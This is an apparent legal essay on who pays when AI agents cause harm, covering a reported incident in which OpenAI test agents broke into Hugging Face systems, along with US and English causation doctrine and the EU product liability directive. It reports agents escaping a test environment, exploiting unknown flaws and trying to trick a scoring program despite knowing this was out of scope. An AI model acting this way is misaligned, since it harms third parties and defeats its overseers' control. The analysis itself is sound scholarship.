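Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes this record as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In court it would probably stress that it did respond. It removed a shared credential from new tests, blocked the vulnerable parts of the store and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The agents then exploited a different, previously unknown flaw. OpenAI could add that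 the managers responsible for detecting incidents had not understood what the messages between agents meant.

The last point is weak, since a company can hardly excuse itself by saying that one team's observations never reached another. The unknown flaw is a better defence, but courts generally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, and seldom whether it could have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. By 5 July OpenAI had strong evidence that its agents would take control of systems without permission. Its decision to resume testing two days later is a claimant's best fact. The May activity on Hugging Face's own site would help a claimant even more if somebody at OpenAI noticed it at the time. If OpenAI discovered it only during the later investigation, Hugging Face would have to argue that a careful company would have looked.

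A claimant also needs to name a precaution that OpenAI should have taken. After the incident, OpenAI found that a model's rate of attempts to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. The automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI can reply that a test with every safeguard on does not measure what a model can do. That is a good reason to remove safeguards that make a model refuse, but a reviewer that only alerts a human need not affect the score.

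Hugging Face would not have to explain why the agents did it, and the investigators disagree about the reason. According to OpenAI, the agents were looking for solutions to the tasks. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers for any task and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. Closer monitoring could have stopped them in either case.

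The loss may be the weakest part of the claim. Hugging Face spent time and money bringing in forensic specialists, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials, but nothing physical was damaged. OpenAI could therefore invoke the economic loss rule, as Anthropic could against PocketOS. Hugging Face would need an exception, or a court willing to treat tampering with a server as damage to property.

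### Intent under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law in the United States, avoids that obstacle because it counts the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion as a loss. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a claimant must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorisation or beyond it, and obtained information as a result. The claimant must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Hugging Face could easily prove most of this, since the agents downloaded four of its private code repositories and the clean-up very probably cost more than $5,000.

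Intent would be difficult to prove. Law firms quoted by the Independent Tribune say that no court has decided how to establish it when an AI program, rather than a human, causes the intrusion. A claimant might try to attribute the agents' state of mind to the company. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports METR's finding that some agents' reasoning showed they knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". A similar statement from a human employee would be close to a confession, but an agent is not a legal person whose knowledge a court can readily impute to the company.

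The employees' intentions don't help a claimant much, because the employees meant to run the tests but not to enter Hugging Face. The claimant would then have to rely on wilful blindness, the doctrine that people who strongly suspect a fact and deliberately avoid confirming it count as knowing it. The alert of 27 June gives that argument some support, but staff who investigate an alert and wrongly decide that a test can continue seem careless rather than wilfully blind.

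Hugging Face would therefore have a problem with either claim. OpenAI's conduct fits negligence, but Hugging Face may not be able to recover its loss that way. The CFAA covers the loss but requires an intention that OpenAI probably didn't have.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the federal Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled on who "accesses" a website when an AI agent navigates it, a question that Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes as new. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for a user. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026, which the Ninth Circuit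 set aside on 4 August.

The court started from the wording of the CFAA, which applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer and so refers to a person. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes its conclusion that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions. Because only the user's browser contacts Amazon, the court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's theory could have exposed ordinary users of the assistant to prosecution.

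The court ruled only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on the evidence so far, and said it was not addressing tort claims. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether Amazon had authorised the access or suffered enough loss, and that the case continues in the lower court. Cooley thinks the result might change if a company exercised more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the website directly. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, worries that courts will now have to look for an "undefined and currently invisible line" beyond which the software provider becomes the legally relevant actor.

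OpenAI was probably beyond that line. No customer was using a browser during its tests. OpenAI set the tasks and ran the agents on its own systems, so if an agent is a tool, OpenAI was the one using it. The ruling may even help Hugging Face show that OpenAI accessed its computers. It doesn't help show intent, because nobody at OpenAI asked the agents to go to Hugging Face, whereas Perplexity's users did ask the assistant to go to Amazon.

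### What AB 316 changes

Under California's AB 316, published by Public.Law as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The defendant can still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

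Without AB 316, OpenAI might have argued that the agents' own decisions broke the chain of causation between its tests and the harm, as a stranger's unexpected crime sometimes does. The statute bars a company from arguing that its agent acted on its own, but the company may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, and much of the same evidence would support both arguments. A sensible court could consider that evidence when deciding whether the company was careful, and disregard it when deciding whether the company has to answer for the agent at all. If courts don't keep those questions separate, the statute will achieve little in negligence cases.

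AB 316 also does not relieve the claimant of proving intent under the CFAA. Intent is an element of the claim, so a defendant who denies it is not raising the defence that AB 316 bars. In any event, a California statute cannot change a federal one.

The statute helps even less when the cause is unknown, because it contains no presumption and does not shift the burden of proof. Hugging Face could not use it on 17 July because there was no defendant to whom it could apply.

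Suppose the pharmacy example happened in California, and the patient sued the model developer, the vendor and the pharmacy. None of them could argue that the agent had cancelled the prescription of its own accord. But the developer could point to a 55% chance that the cause lay elsewhere, and the vendor could point to a 70% chance. The pharmacy could argue that it had chosen and supervised the agent carefully. AB 316 permits all three arguments, and the patient could lose to all three defendants.

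The result could be different if the vendor had trained its own model. There would then be a 75% chance that the fault lay in its product, and AB 316 would stop the vendor from discounting the 45% chance of model error as an inexplicable act of the machine. The patient might still have to prove carelessness or a defect. The statute therefore helps a claimant when one company's product fails for reasons nobody can explain, but it does not help the claimant identify which of several companies was at fault.

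### Meta and its outside evaluator

An outside tester can bring that uncertainty back. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing. It told the Independent Tribune that Irregular, an independent company that evaluates its models, had inadvertently given the model internet access through a configuration error. Irregular did not immediately respond to the newspaper's request for comment, so this account comes only from Meta.

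Even if Meta is right, the error does not fully explain the harm. The model needed internet access to reach the other company, but that access would have been harmless if the model had not attacked a real target. Each contribution scores 1 on Hu and colleagues' measure. AB 316 does not prevent Meta from blaming Irregular, because Meta is blaming another company's fault, not the model's autonomy. The victim would do best to sue both companies and let them argue over their shares of liability. One expert in the Independent Tribune article compares this to a homeowner suing a shop over a faulty product and the shop then pursuing the manufacturer.

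OpenAI ran its own tests, so it cannot blame an outside evaluator. It could still blame the maker of the software store, whose product had previously unknown flaws, and Hugging Face, which has since closed the weaknesses that the agents used and improved its weekend alerts. California law reduces a claimant's damages by its share of the fault. If Hugging Face lost $1 million and a jury held it 20% responsible, it would recover at most $800,000.

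Later victims may find negligence easier to prove than Hugging Face would, because a company will find it harder to call an escape unforeseeable as more agents escape from tests. Lotz (2026) writes in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that tens of thousands of other possible cases of problematic behaviour by agents had already been reported by the end of September.

### The lawsuit Hugging Face did not bring

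Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue OpenAI, although he told CBS in August that he feared cyberattacks by AI agents whose creators are not accountable. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other state attorneys general had asked it to preserve internal documents. Preserving them would also protect the evidence for any later private claim.

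On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in a California state court. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff" and said LASST sued because Hugging Face was not acting, which he attributed to "structural reasons". OpenAI is a Hugging Face customer.

LASST sues under California's Unfair Competition Law, alleging a breach of the state's computer crime law rather than the CFAA. The state's computer crime law also covers anyone who knowingly "causes" a computer to be accessed without permission. The word "causes" makes it easier to connect OpenAI with its agents' actions, and LASST cites AB 316 to block the defense that the agents acted by themselves. But LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. According to Lotz, it alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either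 with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", and cites the company's decision to disable safeguards and give agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

LASST must also show an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the incident. That may be enough, because in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a loss under the Unfair Competition Law, provided the organisation had not spent it on the lawsuit. It is less clear that AB 316 covers this injury, because the law applies to an AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and the agents never touched LASST's systems.

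The suit asks for injunctions and legal fees, but not damages. Even if LASST wins, Hugging Face will bear the cost of the intrusion.

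## Court rulings on harms whose author is unidentified

Hugging Face eventually learned whose agents had broken in. The patient in the pharmacy example knows from the start which companies supplied the agent and its model, but may never learn which of them, if any, caused the injury. Under the ordinary rule of proof, the patient loses. The claim against the model developer fails because there is only a 45% chance that the model erred, and the claim against the vendor fails because the chance that it was at fault is only 30%. Suing them together doesn't help, because the court considers each defendant separately, so both win even though there is a 75% chance that one of them was at fault.

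In some cases, including ones about shotguns and asbestos, courts have relaxed the rule that a claimant must prove who caused the harm. Each time they set conditions, which determine whether the ruling can help someone harmed by an AI agent.

### The falling barrel and the unconscious patient

In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a building in Liverpool and hit a man in the street. He could not show what anyone inside had done wrong, but the English judges ruled for him. They reasoned that barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless, and they thought it preposterous to expect an injured passer-by to find witnesses from inside the building. The flour dealer had to prove that he was not at fault. Lawyers call this rule *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

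The modern American form of the rule has three conditions. The accident must be a kind that does not ordinarily happen without negligence, its cause must have been under the defendant's exclusive control, and the claimant must not have contributed to it. A company that trained its own model, wrote the agent's software and ran both on its own servers would be in much the same position as the flour dealer. In the pharmacy example, no company had exclusive control.

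In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), the Supreme Court of California applied the rule to a group of defendants. Joseph Ybarra testified that, before his appendix was removed in hospital, the anaesthetist laid him back against two hard objects near the top of his shoulders. He woke with pain in his right shoulder, and the muscles around it later wasted away. He sued the doctors, the hospital's owner and two nurses. They replied that he could not say which of them had hurt him, or with what, and that some of them were not responsible for the others. The trial judge dismissed the case.

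The Supreme Court of California reinstated Ybarra's claim. It held that everyone who had controlled his body, or the instruments that might have injured him, had to give an explanation. The court said the purpose of the rule is to help a claimant when the defendant has practical access to the main evidence and the claimant does not. Without it, an unconscious patient could recover only if the staff chose to reveal who had been careless. The court added that a patient should not be left without a remedy because a modern hospital brings together many people with different employers. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1949), a second trial ended in judgment against all the defendants, even though staff had testified that they saw nothing that could have caused the injury.

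This ruling fits the pharmacy example best. The patient could not observe the agent at work, just as Ybarra could not observe his operation. The developer, the vendor and the pharmacy each controlled part of the system, and only they could have kept records that would explain what happened. The ruling also lets the patient use the 75% figure, because the patient would not have to choose between the developer and the vendor. The pharmacy would also have to explain its part, for instance why it let an agent cancel prescriptions without a pharmacist's approval.

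One of the companies' answers would be that an agent can go wrong without anyone's negligence. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report on policy towards harm by AI agents, observes that such harm may occur "even absent grossly negligent design or implementation". The patient could reply that models are known to make mistakes, and that a careful business would not let one stop a patient's medicine unchecked. This is a good argument against the pharmacy and the vendor but a weaker one against the developer, which may not have known that anyone was using its model for prescriptions.

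The developer could also argue that, unlike the hospital staff, it never had the patient in its care. The Supreme Court of California partly addressed this point in a discussion of exploding soda bottles, where it said that a bottler remains subject to the rule after the bottle leaves its hands, provided the claimant shows that the bottle's condition did not change afterwards. A vendor that runs a model exactly as supplied resembles the shop that sold the bottle. But vendors often retrain models or write long instructions for them, and the developer could then argue that its product had changed.

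The court in Ybarra did not say how far its reasoning extends beyond patients injured while unconscious, so a judge could decline to apply it to software. A judge who did apply it would have to decide whether the companies are liable when they cannot explain the failure because the logs are gone. The result of Ybarra's second trial suggests that they would be, and the patient could then collect the full €200,000.

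### Two hunters and one shot

In November 1945, Charles Summers went quail hunting with Harold Tice and a Mr Simonson. Both of his companions fired at a bird that flew between them and Summers, although they knew where he was standing. One pellet hit his eye and another his lip. The pellet in the eye accounted for most of the damages, and it must have come from one gun or the other. Each man had a 50% chance of having fired it, so neither was more likely than not to have done so.

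In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California held two hunters each liable for the whole of Summers's injury. Both had negligently fired towards him, and both would have escaped liability if he had to prove which one hit him. The court therefore shifted the burden of proof to the hunters, "each to absolve himself if he can", and left them to divide the damages between themselves. Lawyers call this alternative liability.

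In *Summers v. Tice*, the court drew on *Ybarra* and noted that defendants are ordinarily better placed to explain an accident, but Tice and Simonson knew no more than Summers about whose pellet had hit him. The same court later confirmed that alternative liability does not require the defendants to know more than the claimant. The claimant must sue everyone who could have caused the harm and prove that each of them was careless.

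The pharmacy example fails the first condition because there is a 25% chance that an attacker caused the injury, and nobody can find that attacker. It may also fail the second. If the developer trained and tested its model as carefully as anyone could and the model still made a rare mistake, the vendor would be the only careless company in court, and there would be a 70% chance that its carelessness did not cause the injury. Tice would have had a much stronger defence if Simonson had not been careless and the shot might have come from an unidentified third person.

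If both companies were careless, the patient still has an argument. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, requires proof that one of the defendants caused the harm, and a 75% chance makes that more likely than not. But in *Summers* one of the two men had certainly fired the shot, so a court would be extending the ruling if it accepted a one-in-four chance that neither defendant was responsible.

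### Liability by market share

Between 1941 and 1971, American drug companies sold diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages. Some daughters of the women who took it developed precancerous growths or, at least ten years later, cancer. By then few could find out which company had made their mothers' pills. Judith Sindell, one of the daughters, sued eleven of the roughly 200 companies that had made the drug.

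In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California rejected alternative liability because the company that made the DES pills Sindell's mother took might well not be in court. It created a new rule instead. If the claimant sues companies that together sold a "substantial share" of the drug, each must pay a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills in question. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born. Sindell said that six or seven companies had sold 90% of the drug. If so, there was only a 10% chance that the maker of her mother's pills would escape liability.

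The Supreme Court of California did not define a "substantial" share of the market, but in 1985 it decided that one manufacturer's 10% of national sales was not enough. In 1988 it ruled that a company never has to cover another company's share. A claimant who sues companies with 90% of the market therefore recovers at most 90% of her loss.

Market-share liability suits DES because every company made the drug from the same formula, so a company with 20% of sales probably caused about 20% of the injuries. AI models differ in how often they make mistakes, and the same model can be harmless in one deployment and dangerous in another. Suppose developer A handles 60% of all prescriptions managed by agents and wrongly cancels one in a million, while developer B handles the other 40% and wrongly cancels six in a million. B causes 80% of the wrongful cancellations, but under a market-share rule it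 would pay for only 40% of them, and A would pay for three times as many as it caused.

A court could weight each share by the product's error rate, but that rate depends on the model version, the vendor's safeguards and the tools each customer connects. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, even reliable usage figures may not exist.

The rule also doesn't address the problem in the pharmacy example, where the patient knows which companies made the agent but not what went wrong. It was applied in Sindell because the plaintiff knew that DES had caused her illness but could not identify the manufacturer. Market shares might help somewhat when nobody knows whose agent did the damage, provided the possible defendants all ran much the same product in much the same way.

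### Asbestos and the risk of disease

English judges took a different approach because their cases involved several employers who had exposed the same worker to asbestos. Inhaled asbestos dust can cause mesothelioma, a type of cancer, decades later. More exposure makes the disease more likely, but doctors could not determine which exposure had caused it in a particular worker. A worker with two negligent employers could therefore prove that one of them had caused the disease, but not which one.

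In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), the House of Lords allowed such workers and their widows to recover damages by showing that an employer had negligently and materially increased the risk of the disease the worker developed. Lord Bingham, the senior judge, limited his ruling to cases in which every cause other than asbestos at work could be ruled out and the claimant could not prove more because of "the current limits of human science". He accepted that an employer might pay for a disease it had not caused, but he thought it worse to leave the victims with nothing.

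The House of Lords returned to the *Fairchild* rule four years later in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006). Mr Barker had inhaled asbestos while working for two negligent employers, one of which was now insolvent, and also as a self-employed plasterer who had not looked after his own safety. The judges held that the rule applied even though he was responsible for some of the exposure. But they decided by four votes to one that each employer should pay only for its share of the risk, an approach known as proportional liability. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that a defendant who certainly caused an injury is not entitled to pay less because someone else caused it too, but that if the defendant only *may* have caused it, fairness favours dividing liability by probability, which "would smooth the roughness of the justice".

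One of the other appeals decided with Barker's illustrates the drawback of proportional liability. Two insolvent employers accounted for more than 83% of the period in which a Mr Patterson was exposed to asbestos. His family therefore stood to recover only about 17% of the damages, whereas joint and several liability would have required the two solvent employers to pay everything. There was a major public outcry, according to Insurance Law Monthly's *Compensation Act 2006*. Parliament restored joint and several liability in section 3 of the *Compensation Act 2006*, but only for mesothelioma. When the Court of Appeal later extended the *Fairchild* rule to lung cancer caused by asbestos, proportional shares still applied and the claimant recovered only part of his damages, as the employment-law publisher At Work Partnership reported.

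Under proportional liability, the developer in the pharmacy example would pay €90,000 and the vendor €60,000. The attacker's €50,000 would go uncollected, so the patient would receive €150,000. If the vendor were insolvent, the patient would receive €90,000. Under joint and several liability, the companies would also cover the attacker's share, and the patient could claim all €200,000 from either.

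These figures assume that the whole risk came from carelessness. In *Barker*, employers paid only for the part of the risk their breach of duty had created. If two-thirds of the model's errors would have happened however carefully the developer had trained it, only 15 of the developer's 45 percentage points count, and the developer owes €30,000.

An English court would probably not reach these calculations, because Lord Hoffmann made it an essential condition that the rival causes work by the same mechanism. Two kinds of dust that cause a cancer in the same way would qualify, but asbestos and cigarettes would not. He was following *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), where a doctor gave a premature baby too much oxygen and the baby went blind. Excess oxygen was one of five possible causes, and the baby had also suffered from the other four. The House of Lords held that the doctor's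 mistake was no evidence of which of the five had caused the blindness, and ordered a new trial on causation.

The pharmacy example looks more like *Wilsher* than *Fairchild*. A model that misreads a date, a program that matches the wrong patient record and an outsider who plants an instruction have little in common except that each could have led to the cancelled prescription. A claimant could call them all "bad input to the command that cancels prescriptions", but a description that broad would also put asbestos and cigarette smoke in the same category because people inhale both. The *Fairchild* rule would fit better if a hospital's agent and a pharmacy's agent could both cancel the same prescription, ran on the same model and lacked the same safeguard.

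The missing logs create another difficulty, because somebody could have kept them in the pharmacy example, whereas the asbestos victims could not prove more because of the limits of science. An English court may therefore prefer to hold the missing logs against whoever should have kept them.

### The case for proportional liability

Lord Hoffmann defended proportional shares as fair, and they also give companies a better reason to take care. The table shows what the developer and the vendor would each pay if the pharmacy example happened 100 times with the same probabilities and both were careless every time. The figures for joint and several liability are based on the two splitting the attackers' share in proportion to their own.

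| | Harm caused | Ordinary rule | Proportional liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | €9 million | €0 | €9 million | €12 million |
| Vendor | €6 million | €0 | €6 million | €8 million |
| Attackers | €5 million | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Patients' uncompensated loss | | €20 million | €5 million | €0 |

Under the ordinary rule, neither company ever pays, because neither is more than 50% likely to have caused the injury in any single case. If the vendor spent €1 million on a safeguard that prevented half of the injuries its software causes, patients would save €3 million but the vendor would save nothing. Under proportional liability, the safeguard would cut the vendor's bill by €3 million, so the vendor would have good reason to pay for it.

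The ordinary rule also gives companies a reason to split their operations into separate companies. A vendor that trains its own model has a 75% chance of being at fault each time, so it could pay the full €20 million. If it moves the model into a separate company, both companies may pay nothing, although the agent is just as dangerous. Lord Bingham noticed a similar loophole in *Fairchild*. Without a special rule, an employer could have avoided all mesothelioma claims by hiring only workers whom earlier employers had already exposed to too much asbestos.

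In *Sindell*, the Supreme Court of California also relied on deterrence, reasoning that a manufacturer is best placed to find defects in its products and that liability gives it an incentive to do so. But this incentive works only if the shares of liability follow the real risks. A vendor that expects experts to assign it 30% of the liability whatever it does has little reason to improve its software.

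### Objections and replies

Many people find it wrong to make a company pay for an injury it probably did not cause. Dissenting in *Sindell*, a four-to-three decision, Justice Richardson objected that a manufacturer might have to pay even if it was much more likely than not that it "played no role whatever" in the claimant's injury. He added that tort law had for over a century insisted on matching a defendant's conduct to a claimant's harm. In the pharmacy example, an award of €90,000 is certain to be the wrong amount, because the developer caused either the whole €200,000 injury or none of it.

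Defenders of proportional liability can answer that the ordinary rule is wrong more often. It leaves the patient with nothing, even though there is a 75% chance that one of the two companies owed €200,000. They can also point out that under *Barker*, an employer who had taken proper care paid nothing. Those who paid had all exposed a worker to a danger they should have prevented, and only luck determined whether the disease followed. This reply is stronger for large companies than for small ones. A developer involved in thousands of cases will pay about the right total, as the table shows, but a small vendor that only ever faces one claim may pay €60,000 for something it did not do, with no other cases to offset the error.

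The reply fails under strict liability, because even a careful developer can owe damages. The developer has a real grievance if the defect in its product may not have contributed to the injury. It would be sensible to require proof that its product was actually defective before asking it to pay a share of the damages.

Critics also doubt that courts can reliably assign a probability to each possible cause. Judges in asbestos cases could compare how long each employer had exposed a worker, and those in the DES cases could use the drug companies' sales figures. An expert who says there is a 45% chance that a model failed may be mostly guessing, and Lord Justice Toulson thought such figures illusory for past events. Lord Hoffmann disagreed. Courts already estimate the chance that a broken ankle will cause trouble later, or that a lawsuit the claimant lost the chance to pursue would have succeeded,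 and he saw no reason they could not do the same for causes.

The ordinary rule depends just as much on uncertain estimates, and small errors in them matter more. If an expert puts the chance of model error at 51% when the right figure is 49%, the developer pays €200,000 instead of nothing. Under proportional liability, the same mistake adds €4,000 to what the developer pays.

The more serious problem with agents is that companies can influence the estimate. Every ten percentage points that a company's expert shifts to an unknown attacker reduces the patient's compensation by €20,000, and the attacker is not in court to dispute it. A developer owes €200,000 if its log shows that the model erred, but only €90,000 if the log disappears. Proportional liability therefore rewards the loss of evidence, although less than the ordinary rule, under which the developer would owe nothing. It would need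 penalties for lost records, or a rule against assigning any share to an attacker without evidence of an attack.

Proportional liability could also hurt claimants if courts applied it everywhere. If a vendor that trained its own model is 75% likely to have caused a patient's €200,000 loss, the patient now recovers the full amount but would then recover only €150,000. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a cancer diagnosis and reduced the patient's chance of survival. The House of Lords refused to compensate him for the lost chance, partly out of a related worry that doing so would change the rules for all medical negligence. Proportional liability for agents is therefore best used as a fallback when the defendants were careless, the claimant could not have obtained better evidence, and no single cause is more than 50% likely.

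### How jurors might assign cause

In the United States, a jury often decides who caused an injury. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) examines how ordinary people make such judgements when an AI is involved. Nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States took part in its five online experiments. Each participant read a short story in which somebody's bank account was hacked, then rated from 0 to 100 how far each party had caused the loss. Participants also rated each party's blame, how foreseeable the outcome was to that party, and how likely the outcome would have been without it.

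The researchers varied who gave the instructions and who chose the method. These are the average ratings for causing the loss:

| Story | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 82 | 62 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 |
| AI decides both to seek money and to hack | 48 | 78 |
| AI orders the hacking, human carries it out | 84 | 56 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 93 | 27 |

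When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants held the human more responsible in either role. When one party asked only for money, participants mostly blamed the party that chose to hack. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people were responding to autonomy, and saw an AI that follows an explicit order as more like a tool.

People's judgments of cause also differed from but-for causation. In the first story, participants thought the loss would have been about as unlikely without the human as without the AI, yet they rated the human 20 points higher as a cause. A judge can instruct jurors to consider only what would have happened otherwise, but jurors may also consider who meant to cause the loss.

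Two of the experiments resemble a dispute over an agent's supply chain. In one, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had either ignored a warning from its own safety tests or skipped the tests. Participants considered the developer a major cause despite its distance from the hacking, and their ratings differed little between the two versions. Ratings for the AI hardly changed, but ratings for the user fell. In the other, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the method, participants rated the tool 78, the model 69 and the user 25. The user's rating was 51 when the story presented the AI as a single system.

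These results suggest that a deployer should describe the supply chain to a jury in as much detail as possible. In the pharmacy example, the pharmacy would benefit from explaining that one company built the model and another built the software around it. This might hurt the vendor, because jurors could see its software as the part that cancelled the prescription, even though the experts think a model error is more likely. Since an AI cannot pay damages, jurors who mainly blame the agent would also have to decide which company should pay, which the experiments did not ask participants to do.

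The stories also made clear what each party had done, whereas the difficulty in the pharmacy example is that this is uncertain. They involved a deliberate crime rather than a mistake, and participants neither heard from lawyers nor discussed the case with other jurors. Real verdicts are still scarce, even for self-driving technology. According to Haykel, the first US jury verdict holding a car maker liable for a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot came in August 2025, and the jury found Tesla only partly responsible.

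## The EU Product Liability Directive's presumptions

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) relaxes the rules of proof for almost every product, including software, whereas the judges in *Ybarra*, *Summers* and *Fairchild* did so for one kind of case at a time. It replaces a 1985 directive and keeps its principle that a manufacturer is strictly liable for a defective product. It adds a right to see the manufacturer's evidence, and presumptions that help a claimant when the evidence does not establish what happened. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn it into national law.

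### Products, manufacturers and components

Article 4 of the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product. According to the recitals (introductory paragraphs that explain the articles and guide judges), this applies whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and a company that provides an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product. A chatbot vendor might therefore argue that a wrong answer is only information, but a vendor whose agent has cancelled a prescription could hardly argue that.

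A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public at large is entitled to expect. The manufacturer's care is irrelevant, and a warning does not make an unsafe product safe. Under a recital on software that learns or changes after its sale, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

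The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The directive as first published applied to products marketed after 9 December, and the old directive covers only those marketed before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

The date is harder to apply to software than to most physical products, because software is often updated after it is sold. If the vendor in the pharmacy example first sold its agent in November 2026, the old rules govern it. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian software makers, that it was disputed whether those rules covered software at all. A later update brings the agent under the new rules only if it amounts to a "substantial modification". Unless product safety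 law sets its own threshold, this means a change that the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee and that makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way. An update that lets an agent cancel prescriptions, when it could previously only draft reminders, would probably qualify. It is less clear whether replacing the underlying model with a newer version would.

For agents, the most important rule is that a manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defective component it built into its product, alongside the component's own manufacturer. A vendor that builds another company's model into its agent is therefore liable to the patient for defects in the model as well as in its own code. The vendor is also liable for defects in free software that volunteers wrote if it builds that software into its agent, although the volunteers themselves are exempt because they did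 not supply it commercially.

A vendor could try to avoid this rule by selling an agent without a model and leaving each customer to connect one through the customer's own account. The vendor is liable for a component only if it supplied the component or consented to its integration, and the recitals add that merely making a connection technically possible, or recommending certain brands, is not consent. If the customer chose a bad model, the vendor would argue that the model was never part of its product. Courts may not accept this from a vendor whose agent is useless without a model, but the rule gives vendors a reason to sell agents this way.

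A patient in Europe can often sue a company in the EU instead of one on another continent. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and any authorised representative in the EU are also liable. A patient who cannot identify a liable company in the EU can ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. If the distributor does neither within one month, it becomes liable itself. This rule helps victims who know who sold an agent but not who made it. It does not help a website owner who cannot identify the seller because the agent that overwhelmed the site was a stranger's.

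The directive does not make a deployer liable merely for using an agent. In Januschewsky's example, a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT does not become a manufacturer by doing so. A pharmacy that built its own agent would count as a manufacturer, because Article 4 also covers anyone who develops a product for their own use, and the rules apply from the product's first commercial use even if it is never sold. In the pharmacy example the agent came from a vendor, so the patient would need contract law or negligence to hold the pharmacy liable.

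### The right to see the evidence

Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The patient might ask for the vendor's test results, complaints from other pharmacies, the agent's instructions at the time and a list of the model versions in use that week. The defendant may have to compile new documents, and the judge can require the evidence in a form that a layperson can understand. Orders must be necessary and proportionate, and judges must protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who can attend a hearing.

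Nobody yet knows how much evidence makes a claim plausible. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that the directive does not define "plausible". The law firm, which writes for manufacturers, also worries that the Dutch draft law does not protect confidential documents well enough.

Article 9 also applies only to the parties to a lawsuit, so a patient who sues the vendor alone has to rely on national procedure to get the model developer's records. The simplest remedy is to sue both. A more serious limit is that a defendant has to disclose only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which excludes a log that it deleted months ago.

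### Five routes to a presumption

Article 10 begins with the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. It then lists five situations that create a rebuttable presumption.

| Situation | What the claimant must show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld evidence | The defendant failed to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires | Defect |
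| Breach of safety law | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| Obvious malfunction | An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the damage | Defect |
| Typical damage | The product is defective, and such defects typically cause such damage | Causal link |
| Excessive difficulty | Proof is excessively difficult, and the defect or the link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

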